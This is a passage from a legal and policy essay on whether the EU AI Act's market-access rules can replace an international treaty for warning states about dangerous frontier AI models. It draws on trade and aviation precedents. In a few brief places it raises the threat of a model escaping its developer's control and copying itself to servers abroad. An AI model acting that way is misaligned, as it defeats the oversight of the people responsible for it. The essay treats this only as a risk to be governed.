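They described four channels for the de jure effect. Other governments may copy EU rules because they consider them well designed, or the EU may promote its rules in international bodies, such as those that set technical standards. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home so that local competitors bear the same costs. The EU can also make trade or other benefits conditional on similar rules, but they thought this implausible for AI. They expected China to be more likely than the US federal government to copy EU rules, because China has often borrowed from EU law, though they doubted that Beijing would limit its own uses of AI.

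The case for relying on EU market rules instead of a treaty is stronger if other countries copy the AI Act. If Brazil adopted a similar law, for example, developers would have to notify the Brazilian government directly, as well as the EU. The second notice would take little extra work, since the company would have written most of it already. Enough national laws of this kind would give many governments the information that a treaty would have promised them, although a small country might struggle to make a large developer comply.

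### The argument for substitution

The argument begins with distrust between governments. Under the 2001 articles, the United States would have to tell China what its leading laboratories were about to build, and China would have to do the same. Each would suspect the other of using the national-security exception to withhold the most important facts. The AI Act avoids this problem by putting the duty on companies. An American developer and a Chinese one can each report to the AI Office without either government revealing anything to the other. The system also doesn't depend on a home government being willing to judge its own most valuable company harshly.

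This view also relies on the AI Act's stronger enforcement. Argentina won only a declaration in the Pulp Mills case, whereas a developer that breaks the AI Act risks a large fine and the loss of the European market. Bradford argues more generally that treaties are hard to conclude when states disagree about the benefits of common standards, and that even a signed treaty may go unenforced. Bradford calls regulatory power "one of the few areas where unilateralism still works".

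The Act also needs no ratification outside the EU. A treaty on frontier AI would achieve little unless the countries with leading developers joined it, so any one of a handful of legislatures could prevent it from working. The same concentration helps the Commission, because a few companies build most frontier models and nearly all of them want European customers. It can therefore reach much of the industry through a dozen or so firms. Siegmann and Anderljung add that firms in such a concentrated market can more easily settle on the same strategy. If all of them apply EU rules worldwide, none loses customers to a less careful rival. They cite the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech, which Google, Facebook and other large platforms implemented globally.

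The last step in the argument is that the EU's rules also protect people in states outside the EU. If the AI Office persuades a developer to fix a dangerous model, people in Kenya are safer too, without their government paying or signing anything. Supporters can answer the objection that nobody has warned Kenya by pointing out that the 2001 articles are about preventing harm, and require notice mainly because it helps the states concerned to agree on precautions. On this view, a government whose people have escaped the danger has lost little by not hearing of it.

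### Public goods without everyone's consent

Nico Krisch's *The Decay of Consent* (2014) places this argument in a longer history. Krisch examined antitrust, climate change and the financing of terrorism, and found that treaty law had kept much of its consensual character but that states were increasingly bypassing it through informal arrangements and unilateral action. Many lawyers had expected powerful institutions with majority voting to take over instead, because they had concluded that a legal system built on the consent of every state could not supply global public goods. These are goods, such as a stable climate, that benefit people everywhere and from which nobody can be excluded.

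Antitrust is the closest parallel to frontier AI. In 1945 an American court held that US antitrust law could apply to agreements foreign companies had made abroad if those agreements were meant to affect the American market and did so. Other jurisdictions, including the EU, later made similar claims, while attempts to negotiate global competition rules failed. Companies that operate worldwide now have to satisfy several competition authorities, although no treaty established this system. Krisch, drawing on Bradford's work, notes that the stricter European rules typically prevail over the more permissive American ones.

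Public goods are usually underprovided because everyone waits for somebody else to pay. The EU has its own reason to act, since it wants to protect its population, and companies bear much of the cost. How much other countries benefit depends on the safeguard. Preventing a model from escaping protects everybody, and no company could limit that protection to Europeans. But a company can switch off a filter on dangerous answers for users outside Europe.

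Krisch shows that governance without universal consent is common, but this does not establish that it is good. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, call Krisch's article "primarily descriptive" and point to its concern about hierarchy. Krisch also finds the normative case against consent one-sided because it leaves out arguments about who should make decisions. A supporter of market access can accept all this and still maintain that an imperfect EU regulator is better than a nonexistent treaty.

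### What the view takes for granted

The argument holds only if every developer able to build a dangerous model, including those in China, wants European customers enough to accept the EU's conditions, and does not find it easier to keep its most capable models out of Europe. The Commission must also learn of a danger in time to prevent it, which for some dangers means during training. It needs staff who can recognise the danger in a company's documents, and it must be willing to act when the company's home government objects.

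For the EU's market-access rules to replace a treaty, the safeguards they produce must also protect people outside Europe, either because the company builds them into every version of the model or because other states require them too. If a serious risk remains despite the safeguards, governments elsewhere will still need a warning so that they can prepare their hospitals, banks and power grids. The Commission or the company must be willing and legally able to give that warning.

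## The view that a unilateral rule protects only those who made it

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model is unusually good at breaking into a kind of mobile-payment system that millions of Kenyans use every day and few Europeans use. Under a treaty modelled on the 2001 articles, the state of origin would have to warn Kenya. Under the AI Act, the developer would first have to decide whether this was a systemic risk, which depends on a few words about the EU. Critics of the market-access route can use those words to argue that a rule one jurisdiction makes for its own market protects other people only by luck, and gives them no way to object when it doesn't protect them.

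### Risks to the "Union market"

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), as given on the European Commission's page, requires "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from damage to public health or security, and the definition does not limit the damage to Europe. Read literally, though, the definition covers a disaster in Kenya only if it also affects the European market. Article 55 (as reproduced on the legal website activemind.legal) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level".

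The Act's purposes, listed on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, include a better-functioning internal market and protection against "the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". "In the Union" could describe the effects or the systems. If it describes the systems, the Act is also meant to prevent a system running in Europe from harming Kenyans. Neither reading covers a system that runs in Kenya and harms Kenyans.

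The Act's definition of "widespread infringement" includes a breach that harms people in at least two member states other than the one where it began. This resembles the distinction between a state of origin and the states affected by cross-border harm, but it applies only to EU members.

A developer that read this wording literally could leave the payment systems out of its Model Report. It could also test for harmful manipulation only in the EU's official languages, and never find out how well the model spreads false rumours in Swahili before a Kenyan election.

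A good reply to this view is that the worst risks do not stay in one place. A pathogen released in São Paulo could reach Lisbon within days, and a model that escaped its developer's control could copy itself to servers in any country. Such dangers affect the European market wherever they begin. Article 55 also requires providers to consider the sources of systemic risks, without limiting where those sources may be. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, lists "ripple effects" among the main features of systemic risk in the wider literature, and gives the example of air travel, which spread COVID-19.

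Other parts of the Act support the broad reading. A model's classification depends on its capabilities and computing power, so a developer cannot avoid the duties by showing that the danger lies mostly in Africa. In its published answers, the European Commission describes the duty as covering "systemic risks stemming from those models" and does not mention where the harm occurs. The definition of a serious incident includes a person's death, wherever the person lived, so it gives a provider no obvious ground for failing to report that its model caused a patient's death in Nairobi. It is less certain that a power cut in Kenya would count, because the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from an EU directive.

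The broad reading is convincing for pandemics, escaped models and hacking skills that work on software everyone uses, but much less so for harms that depend on a local language or local equipment. It also leaves open how much the foreign part of a worldwide harm should count. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a provider might count only harm within the EU when measuring severity. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack that would cost €2 billion in the EU and €18 billion elsewhere. The expected cost is €20 million a year for the EU and €200 million for the world. A safeguard costing €50 million a year is therefore worth having only if the provider includes losses outside the EU. The Act does not require providers to make this calculation, but signatories of the Code must explain why they consider the remaining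 risk acceptable, and the explanation may depend on whose losses they included.

Outsiders may not notice which choice the company made. Carey argues that the Act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models might do, and leaves providers to define much of what the term means. Carey's article is concerned with legal certainty and does not discuss foreigners. Still, because the term is vague, a conscientious provider can include Kenya in its assessment, while a less conscientious one can argue for leaving it out.

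### No right to be told, to reply or to be consulted

Even if every developer took the broad view, Kenya would still be relying on other people's good judgement. Under a treaty modelled on the 2001 articles, its government could insist on a warning, a chance to reply and consultations. The AI Act gives Kenya no place in the procedure. The Commission may be free to pass on what it knows, but Kenya cannot insist that it does. Nor can Kenya require the AI Office to test a model, or object when the AI Office accepts a company's explanation.

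Rights of this kind at least allowed Argentina to bring the Pulp Mills case. It won only a declaration, so one could answer that such rights achieve little. But under the Act, the Commission would breach no duty to Kenya if it ignored a Kenyan letter about a model. A right to reply would also bring in useful knowledge before the model's release, because a Kenyan central banker knows things about Kenyan payment systems that nobody in Brussels or San Francisco is likely to know.

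The EU can also change its rules without anyone else's agreement, as it did in 2026. When the European Commission proposed amending the Act, it said that consultations during 2025 had revealed "implementation challenges". The Council of the EU (2026) text records opinions from the European Economic and Social Committee in March and the Committee of the Regions in May, then the Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. These are all EU bodies, which foreign governments could lobby but in which they had no vote.

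The amendments were only partly a retreat. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists two new prohibitions, and the duties for frontier models survived. The objection is that the EU could have weakened those duties without other states' agreement. A state can leave a treaty, often after a period of notice, but it cannot rewrite the terms alone.

The pressure on the EU to relax its rules comes largely from Europeans. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe in *AI regulation* how European companies used fear of falling behind in AI to make the Act friendlier to themselves. They also cite a 2024 report, commissioned by the President of the European Commission, which called the Act and the GDPR too complex and restrictive and urged reform to protect Europe's competitive position. Kenyans who benefit from a safeguard have no comparable way to defend it.

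### A product-safety law for export

Market access may also spread the wrong kind of rule, as Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect*. They studied the Act's final compromise text shortly before its adoption.

They begin with the limits on the EU's powers. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it authority, and protecting fundamental rights does not by itself provide that authority. The Act therefore rests mostly on the EU's power to harmonise the rules of its internal market, and it borrows its methods from product-safety law, which treats a risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its severity. That method works well enough for a machine that might crush someone's hand, but badly for an affront to dignity or for many small intrusions that do serious damage only when they add up. Companies must also turn abstract legal requirements into software,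 with guidance from private standards bodies whose discussions are technical and seldom open to the public.

Almada and Radu expect these weaknesses to spread along with the rules. If a company applies EU standards worldwide, its customers may assume that their rights are safe, while its engineers give low priority to anything the standards do not measure. Governments that lack technical expertise may copy the Act, including its gaps, although most of them have the power to go further. A Brazilian bill, for example, proposed individual rights beyond the Act's technical requirements.

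The criticism is weaker for frontier models. Almada and Radu count the rules on systemic risk among the Act's stricter parts and among those most likely to spread. Multiplying likelihood by severity is a reasonable way to assess the risk of a stolen model or an engineered virus, and the 2001 articles combine the same two quantities. The criticism matters more for discrimination by hiring software than for a pandemic.

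Almada and Radu's account of the Council of Europe's convention on AI is more relevant to the choice between a market rule and a treaty. The negotiations involved the organisation's 46 members and observers such as Argentina, Mexico and the United States. They report that the EU decided to push the convention towards the AI Act's risk-based approach, and that draft instructions to its negotiators called for full compatibility with the Act. The EU's own law thus shaped what the EU would accept in a treaty, whereas supporters of market-access rules tend to present them as a useful stopgap until there is a treaty.

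Almada and Radu also consider the reply that the EU has no duty to care about side effects abroad. They reject it because the EU's founding treaties oblige the EU to promote its values in its relations with the wider world. Critics therefore have a basis in EU law for their complaint, although the EU could promote its values in Kenya without listening to Kenyans.

### The complaint that the EU governs too much

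Many governments have the opposite worry. Politicians elected only by Europeans, and officials who answer to them, influence what a Californian company builds, and so what people in India or Brazil can buy. If a safeguard makes a model refuse legitimate questions about toxic chemicals, an Indian chemist loses a useful tool because of a decision that no Indian voter took part in.

Lancieri and colleagues try to explain when governments will put up with this. In their model, a government first regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity somewhere more lenient while still serving the same customers. Google did the last of these with Google Books, scanning the books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and showing extracts to Europeans. The government can tolerate the evasion or extend its law to conduct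 abroad, and other governments then respond. The result depends on how far countries' preferences differ and how much companies lose if they cannot sell the same product everywhere.

| Outcome | When it arises | Example | Effect on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries tolerate some evasion, and adapting products is cheap | Consumer protection | Potentially high, since rules fit local preferences at little cost |
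| International harmonisation | Governments recognise that conflicting rules cost too much | Cooperation between antitrust authorities | Mostly positive, if countries agree freely and are well informed |
| Unilateral imposition | Companies apply one large market's strict rule everywhere, and other countries do not strongly object | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers | Ambiguous |
| Fragmentation | Countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Content moderation | Ambiguous |

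The Brussels effect is a case of unilateral imposition. Lancieri and colleagues call its effect on welfare ambiguous because the savings from making a single product may or may not exceed what other countries lose by not having the rules they would have chosen. This comparison omits the harm that a lax country's products may do to everyone else, which is the main reason for wanting rules on frontier models. Including that harm makes unilateral imposition look better for a model that could escape than for a phone charger.

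It may also be harder to achieve, because many governments care far more about AI than any did about Apple's old connector. Lancieri and colleagues conclude that neither the EU nor the United States will manage to impose its rules on the other, and they expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation. They suggest that some countries may even accept worse models at home to gain an advantage over their rivals. In a shorter account of the same work, they limit the forecast to the short and medium term and cite the January 2025 US executive order that rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures.

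The forecast may be too pessimistic about safety testing because it covers AI regulation as a whole, including fights over data and chips. A company can obey both an EU rule that requires a test and an American law that doesn't mention it. The two conflict only if the US government forbids the test or forbids the company to share the results with the EU. A ban on sharing results is easier to imagine, since a government might regard a model's hacking abilities as a security secret.

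In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, a chapter published in November 2025, Mok also finds the effect weaker for AI than it was for online services. Mok calls the effect "relatively passive" because it relies on foreign firms wanting European customers, while the United States and China now compete with subsidies and export controls. Other countries want models trained on their own languages and cultures, and they want to control data themselves. In France and Germany, people in industry and government complain that the Act burdens smaller companies.

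Mok still thinks that the size and openness of the European market give the EU influence, and recommends replacing the Brussels effect with a "Brussels Agenda", in which Europe works actively on global standards and institutions. Mok compares an American plan from July 2025, which aimed to win the race with China and export American AI to allies, with a Chinese plan from three days later, which proposed cooperation through the United Nations and shared technology. Mok regards China's plan as a bid for leadership. Even so, Kenya's government might prefer a seat in a Chinese-led forum to complying with EU rules that it had no part in writing.

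### States as trustees for outsiders

Eyal Benvenisti, an international lawyer at Tel Aviv University, has a theory that addresses both the complaint that the EU owes outsiders too little and the complaint that it has too much power over them. His *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) compares a modern state to the owner of a small flat in a crowded high-rise, where two hundred families live and have nowhere else to go. What one family does affects the others, who have no say in it.

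Benvenisti gives three reasons why governments should act as trustees for humanity as well as for their own citizens. First, people cannot govern their own lives if foreign decisions shape them. Second, all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government must justify treating foreigners differently. Third, the earth belongs to everyone, so a state owes others an explanation for its exclusive use of part of it. He derives from these reasons some minimal duties that hold whether or not other states reciprocate. A state may put its own citizens first, but it must take foreigners' interests into account and give those it affects a voice in its decisions. It must also accommodate their interests when this requires no sacrifice, and perhaps when it requires some sacrifice in a catastrophe.

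McCrudden (2013), in *Comment on Eyal Benvenisti, Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, notes that one can discuss Benvenisti's argument in the abstract or use it to test intuitions. The Kenyan payment systems are a fair test case. The EU is not a state, but it makes the kind of regulatory decision Benvenisti has in mind. If the AI Office learned of the danger, a discreet warning to Kenya's central bank would take almost no effort, so on his theory the EU would owe one unless the warning put the information in the wrong hands. The EU would also owe Kenya a hearing before it weakened the duties on frontier models. The argument from standing therefore still holds, but it does not by itself show that a treaty is needed, because the EU could create such a hearing on its own.

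Benvenisti's theory gives less support to the complaint that the EU governs people who did not elect it. Whichever government decides, its choice will affect people who cannot vote it out. An American decision not to regulate a developer, for example, also affects Kenyans and Europeans. The companies have a weak case for saying they have no voice, since they can lobby in Brussels, contest a model's classification and negotiate with the AI Office. The Indian chemist has a stronger case, and under the theory the EU should hear it.

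Benvenisti, however, presents trusteeship as a limit on powerful states and rejects its use to justify intervention. The EU can set terms for its own market without invoking trusteeship, but it would need a similar justification to argue that Kenya can do without a warning because European rules already keep Kenyans safe. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2015) objects that protecting human rights from outside continues to treat people "as objects rather than as agents".

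Benvenisti was answering critics who pointed out that empires had also called themselves trustees. The eighteenth-century jurist Vattel used the idea to defend European settlement on other peoples' land, and the powers that divided Africa at Berlin in 1885 said they cared about the well-being of its inhabitants. Benvenisti keeps the word because of this history. He argues that nobody should simply trust a trustee, so trustees must prove that they serve the people they claim to serve. By this standard, if the European Commission said it was protecting Kenya, it would have to show Kenya how it was doing so.

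The legal force of these minimal duties is uncertain. Benvenisti finds traces of them in existing doctrines, such as the ban on abusing rights and the right of passage through straits. In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) adds that the ICJ's 2025 climate opinion used the phrase "trustees of humanity", and argues that the opinion supports his theory in several respects. But the Court was writing about fairness between generations, and a lawyer would have to read the phrase much more broadly to win Kenya a hearing about software. Until a court accepts that argument or the EU legislates for such hearings, any hearing Kenya gets in Brussels will be at the EU's discretion.

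## The view that market access should enforce an international agreement

The AI Act sets the conditions that a frontier model must meet and uses access to the European market to make companies meet them. A third view accepts this way of enforcing rules but objects to the EU writing rules for other countries. On this view, if Kenya, India and the United States had helped to write the conditions, the EU could still shut out a developer that ignored them, and nobody could complain that Europeans were legislating for the world.

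### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) present the most detailed plan of this kind in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They want governments to create an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies or models. The plan leaves out military AI, where they expect agreement to take longer.

Governments with leading developers would first set up their own regulators and help other countries do the same. Governments would then agree on minimum standards, which the IAIO would write and update. As one possible standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that each country license training runs above a compute threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP (a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk), the companies that carry out large runs, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would have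 to describe a model's data, training procedure and hardware to their national regulator before creating it.

The IAIO would next audit each country, which would have to show that it had a suitable law and could enforce it. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, and would then only have to impose the penalties.

Trade restrictions would put pressure on countries to comply. Members would ban imports of AI products from uncertified countries and of goods whose supply chains include AI from those countries. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. The IAIO would not impose penalties itself. Each member would write the trade restrictions into its own law, and in the stronger version of the plan, a country would have to do so to obtain a certificate.

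That condition addresses a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a violator is a burden, so each state would rather leave it to another. Under the plan, a state that failed to enforce the rules would lose its own certificate, so members could avoid enforcement only by acting together. Trager and colleagues concede that if a key market left, others might follow, and the agreement might shrink to a voluntary version or collapse.

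Proposals to enforce an agreement through market access borrow their design from existing organisations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines. If American regulators conclude that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, they can ban its airlines from the United States. Ships from countries that fall short of international maritime standards risk detention or refusal in foreign ports. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls.

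The record of these bodies is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 even though passenger numbers grew enormously, but better aircraft must explain much of that. Compliance with the Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This shows that more countries adopted the rules, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether criminals laundered less money. They also cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties failed to achieve their aims and that those enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed.

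The plan would have members require that any AI used in developing a product came from a certified country. This would be harder to enforce than a ban on aircraft, because airport staff can see which country an aeroplane comes from. A customs officer cannot tell whether a model from an uncertified country wrote some of the software in a washing machine. A ban limited to the models themselves would be much easier to apply.

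The plan also does little to warn other states. Developers would report to their own government before training, but that government would not have to tell anyone else. Trager and colleagues want national regulators to act as a "firewall", because detailed reports could help rivals copy a model. Kenya would therefore learn that American regulation met the international standard, but not that a particular American model could break into Kenyan payment systems. The members could fix this by making warnings part of the standard. A state that concealed a danger could then lose its certificate, and its companies could lose their exports. That is a much stronger sanction than any that backs the 2001 articles on transboundary harm.

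### Chips as the means of pressure

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would apply the pressure earlier, by restricting access to the chips that developers need for training. The proposal is modelled on nuclear energy, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sets safeguards for nuclear material and checks that states follow them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of such material to states that do not. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to set standards for frontier AI and check that states follow them, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which countries whose regulation did not meet those standards could not import large quantities of the most advanced chips.

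The supply chain makes this feasible. Many steps in making these chips each depend on a single company, and those companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Advanced chips also go out of date too quickly for a country to rely on a stockpile. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of such chips, mainly to limit China's access. These restrictions depend on alliances, whereas under Belfield's agreement a country could escape restriction by regulating its developers properly.

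A ban on chips has one clear advantage over a ban on products in preventing harm, which is that it can stop the training run. A product ban hurts a developer only when it has something to sell, and by then the dangerous model exists. But a chip ban would be a poor way to discipline the United States, where many of the leading developers are and where companies design the chips. Europe has some leverage of its own because the Netherlands makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, though using it against an ally would be far more hostile than asking a company for documents.

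Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres, and might eventually inspect them, whereas the IAIO would normally examine governments. Belfield describes this as a difference of degree. Governments would probably learn more from an agency that looked at individual projects. Belfield also expects the public institutes that test AI models to want to tell each other when a company plans to start training, which would effectively amount to notification.

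Belfield acknowledges that the controls would encourage smuggling and efforts to train models with fewer chips, and that importers such as the United Arab Emirates could resent a division between countries that are allowed to have the technology and those that are not. Belfield also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Leaving China out would seriously limit a system of warnings, since neither China nor the members would have a duty to tell the other about a dangerous model of their own.

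Countries that neither make advanced chips nor lead in AI can still control access to their markets. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests in passing that these "middle powers" could admit AI agents only if the agents comply with certain standards. Its main proposal is that developers build agents that follow instructions except where doing so would breach a chosen treaty. The two ideas work well together, since Brazil or Kenya could refuse any agent that did not follow a treaty they had helped to write. No middle power has a market as large as Europe's, so they would probably have to act as a group.

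### Whether anyone knows enough to write the rules

These plans assume that governments can agree on a standard worth enforcing. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the EU or any other jurisdiction has found one. Crum draws on experimentalist governance, a theory developed by the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. It describes how jurisdictions act when they face the same problem, none knows the best solution, and nobody is in charge. Each tries its own approach, watches the others, and copies what seems to work.

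Crum argues that the AI Act fits this description better than it fits the Brussels effect. Much of the Act prescribes procedures and leaves the substance to standards and codes that experts and companies write later. National authorities supervise most high-risk uses while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and either of these competing strategies might come to dominate. Other countries would find it hard to copy a law that is still changing. Companies could also offer different versions in different markets, because customers can switch models much more easily than they can leave a social network.

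Some of this applies only weakly to frontier models, since a company can't test a model for hacking skills in Europe alone. Crum also says the Act doesn't address threats to humanity's existence. The Act's general wording on systemic risk leaves most of the detail to others, but the Code of Practice requires signatories to examine the risk of losing control of their models.

Crum's conclusion that "shared standards are more likely to emerge from conversation than from competition" still matters for a treaty. If nobody yet knows which safeguards work, a treaty that fixed them worldwide could spread a mistake, just as an EU law could. A duty to notify carries less of this risk because states can promise to warn each other about dangerous models without agreeing on how to make them safe. It would also help experimentalist governance, which depends on regulators finding out what happened elsewhere.

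Even a modest agreement needs willing governments, and Crum's evidence about their willingness is discouraging. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that China and all the EU's members supported. Supporters of the middle position hope that the prospect of losing access to a market would change such decisions. Governments have tried using market access to influence other governments before, in disputes over shrimp and air travel.

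### Shrimp and sea turtles

Sea turtles drown in shrimp trawlers' nets. American officials developed a trapdoor, known as a turtle excluder device, that lets turtles escape, and the United States made its own trawlers use it in areas where many turtles were dying. In 1989 Congress banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm turtles, unless the exporting country was certified as protecting turtles. The ban at first applied only to the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic (Musto and Redgwell, 2017, *US-import prohibition of certain shrimp and shrimp products (1998)*). An American court then ordered the government to extend it to the whole world by 1 May 1996.

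India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand, which together caught almost a quarter of the world's wild shrimp, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the ban. Malaysia said its shrimp exports to the United States had fallen by 38%, and Pakistan put its loss at about 65% by value. A WTO panel ruled in their favour in May 1998, largely because it feared that such bans would undermine the world trading system if other countries adopted them too.

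In October 1998 the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, rejected that reasoning but still ruled against the United States. It accepted that a country may sometimes make access to its market depend on an exporting country's policies. The trade lawyer Robert Howse regards this as a fundamental change from two earlier disputes over tuna and dolphins, although few people noticed at first because the United States had lost. *WTO Appellate Body assailed for usurping jurisdiction* (Raghavan, 1998) reports that a range of WTO members accused the judges of exceeding their powers.

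The United States lost because of how it had applied the ban. It required exporting countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, whatever their conditions. It turned away shrimp caught with the approved device if they came from the waters of an uncertified country. It had concluded a turtle convention with countries in the Americas in 1996, but had made no serious effort to negotiate with the four complainants. According to the WTO, it also gave countries in the western hemisphere, mainly in the Caribbean, technical and financial help and more time to adapt, which it did not offer the Asian countries.

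The American government kept the law, but in 1999 it issued new guidelines under which a country could qualify with a different programme if it was "comparable in effectiveness". It also sent governments around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia possible terms for a regional convention, and joined talks in Sabah, Perth and Kuantan. In July 2000 the Kuantan meeting produced a memorandum of understanding on turtles, although the negotiators still had to write the accompanying conservation plan.

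Malaysia went back to the WTO and argued that the United States should have concluded an agreement before imposing a ban. In October 2001 the WTO Appellate Body disagreed. It held that the United States had to negotiate seriously and make comparable efforts with different groups of countries, but did not have to reach an agreement, because otherwise any country in the talks could have vetoed the ban by refusing to agree. Malaysia had objected that a state could then offer to negotiate on its own standards, wait for the talks to fail, and carry on as before. This is a good objection, and the Appellate Body's good-faith test only partly answers it. The panel had admitted that such a test might be hard to apply.

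The dispute gives some support to the idea that unilateral pressure leads to agreement. The ban made turtle protection urgent for countries that wanted to sell shrimp, but the United States began serious talks in Asia only after losing at the WTO. The memorandum required pressure on the importing country as well as on the exporters.

If judges applied the same reasoning to AI, the EU would be in a fairly strong legal position. It could keep its conditions while negotiating, and no other government could block them just by refusing a treaty. Because the AI Act applies to each company separately, it also avoids the mistake of rejecting a compliant product because of where it came from. Trager and colleagues' plan comes close to making that mistake, since a careful developer in an uncertified country would lose its customers just as a careless one would. They argue that restrictions based on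 agreed international standards would probably satisfy trade law, though they note that lawyers still debate whether that law covers AI. Their argument is less convincing for a country that never agreed to the standards. An exception for individual companies that could prove their compliance would help, and the American guidelines eventually allowed something similar for shrimp.

The politics are less comparable, because the shrimp exporters had far less economic power than the United States, whereas the main states of origin for frontier AI are the United States and China. A government may also have no court to turn to. In December 2019, the Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs to hear appeals, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The EU therefore cannot count on the kind of ruling that pushed the American government into talks and then approved the result.

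### Flights to and from Europe

The EU has tried to regulate powerful countries' companies in this way. From January 2012, its Emissions Trading System (ETS) covered flights into, out of and within Europe. Airlines had to hand over an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and a flight from San Francisco to Frankfurt needed allowances for the whole journey, including the part over the United States. American airlines challenged the law, but the Court of Justice of the EU upheld it on 21 December 2011, reasoning that an aircraft at a European airport is within the EU's jurisdiction and that the EU may take account of pollution from the rest of the flight.

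Other governments were not persuaded. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and an American law of November 2012 allowed the transport secretary to bar American airlines from taking part. Airbus's parent company complained that China was blocking orders for Airbus aircraft. In November 2012 the European Commission proposed suspending the rules for flights to and from other continents so that ICAO could work on a global scheme. The EU adopted the suspension in April 2013, just before the airlines' first deadline. According to Sandbag's *Putting a seat belt on allowance use* (2026), the rules were limited to flights within the EU from 2013.

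ICAO decided in 2013 to design a global scheme, and in October 2016 it adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). The scheme makes airlines compensate for the growth in their emissions by buying carbon credits (Jendrischik, 2026, *CORSIA*).

| | EU scheme as it applied in 2012 | CORSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Flights covered | All flights into, out of and within Europe | International flights between participating states |
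| Start | January 2012; limited to flights within Europe from 2013 | Voluntary from 2021; compulsory for most states with large aviation sectors from 2027 |
| Emissions that airlines must cover | Every tonne | Only the sector's emissions above a baseline, since 2024 set at 85% of the 2019 level |
| What airlines hand over | Allowances from a limited supply | Credits for reductions elsewhere, such as forest projects |

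Suppose the covered flights emitted 100 million tonnes in 2019 and emit 110 million today. Under the EU's rule, airlines would need 110 million allowances. Under CORSIA, they would need credits for 110 − 85 = 25 million tonnes, less than a quarter as many. Sandbag reports that even under the EU's stricter rule, airlines have exceeded their own share of allowances in every year except 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic grounded flights.

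The timing suggests that European pressure helped to bring about the agreement. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol asked rich countries to limit aviation emissions through ICAO, which still had no binding scheme when the EU acted. ICAO adopted one within five years of the EU's law taking effect. But the threat worked partly because the EU withdrew it, and the governments that had resisted most had a large say in what replaced it.

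The weaker agreement has since become an argument against stricter European rules. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed extending the ETS to flights to the Middle East from 2029. ICAO objected that this "would undermine the only globally harmonized measure" on international aviation emissions (Lecca, 2026, *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East*). A Euronews headline in June had already reported the industry's warning: *European aviation sector warns Brussels climate targets could cause 'international backlash'* (2026). In October IATA, the airlines' trade association, urged governments to reinforce CORSIA (*Ten Years on from CORSIA Agreement, Governments Must Strengthen the Global Framework*, 2026).

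A notification treaty could have the same effect on the AI Act. If the United States and China agreed to tell other states about a model only after its release, they could call the EU's earlier and fuller reporting duplication. A treaty that set a minimum would guard against this if it expressly allowed members to require more. ICAO's safety rules already work this way, since many countries add their own requirements for foreign aircraft.

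Many governments disputed the EU's right to charge airlines for emissions over other countries and the open sea. Cost was probably not the main reason they resisted, since airlines received 85% of the allowances in the aviation cap free in 2012. A government may therefore object to the AI Act's notices even if they take little work to write, particularly if the reports that follow describe a model's ability to attack computer systems.

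A delay in reaching agreement could do more harm in AI than in aviation. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so each year of delay makes climate change a little worse. ICAO adopted CORSIA nearly five years after the EU's aviation law took effect, and the scheme will have taken fifteen years to become compulsory. A single AI model released during negotiations could do the damage that the treaty was meant to prevent. This is a reason to keep the AI Act in force while governments negotiate, as the United States did with its shrimp ban, rather than suspend it, as the EU did with its aviation law for long-haul flights.

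The aviation law also allowed the EU to exempt incoming flights from a country that took its own measures against their emissions. The AI Act has no similar clause for general-purpose models. Such a clause could spare developers duplicate reports if their home state joined a notification agreement and honoured it. The American and Chinese governments would then help their companies by warning other states, and the EU could restore the full requirements if the warnings stopped.

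## Does the Commission learn of dangerous models in time?

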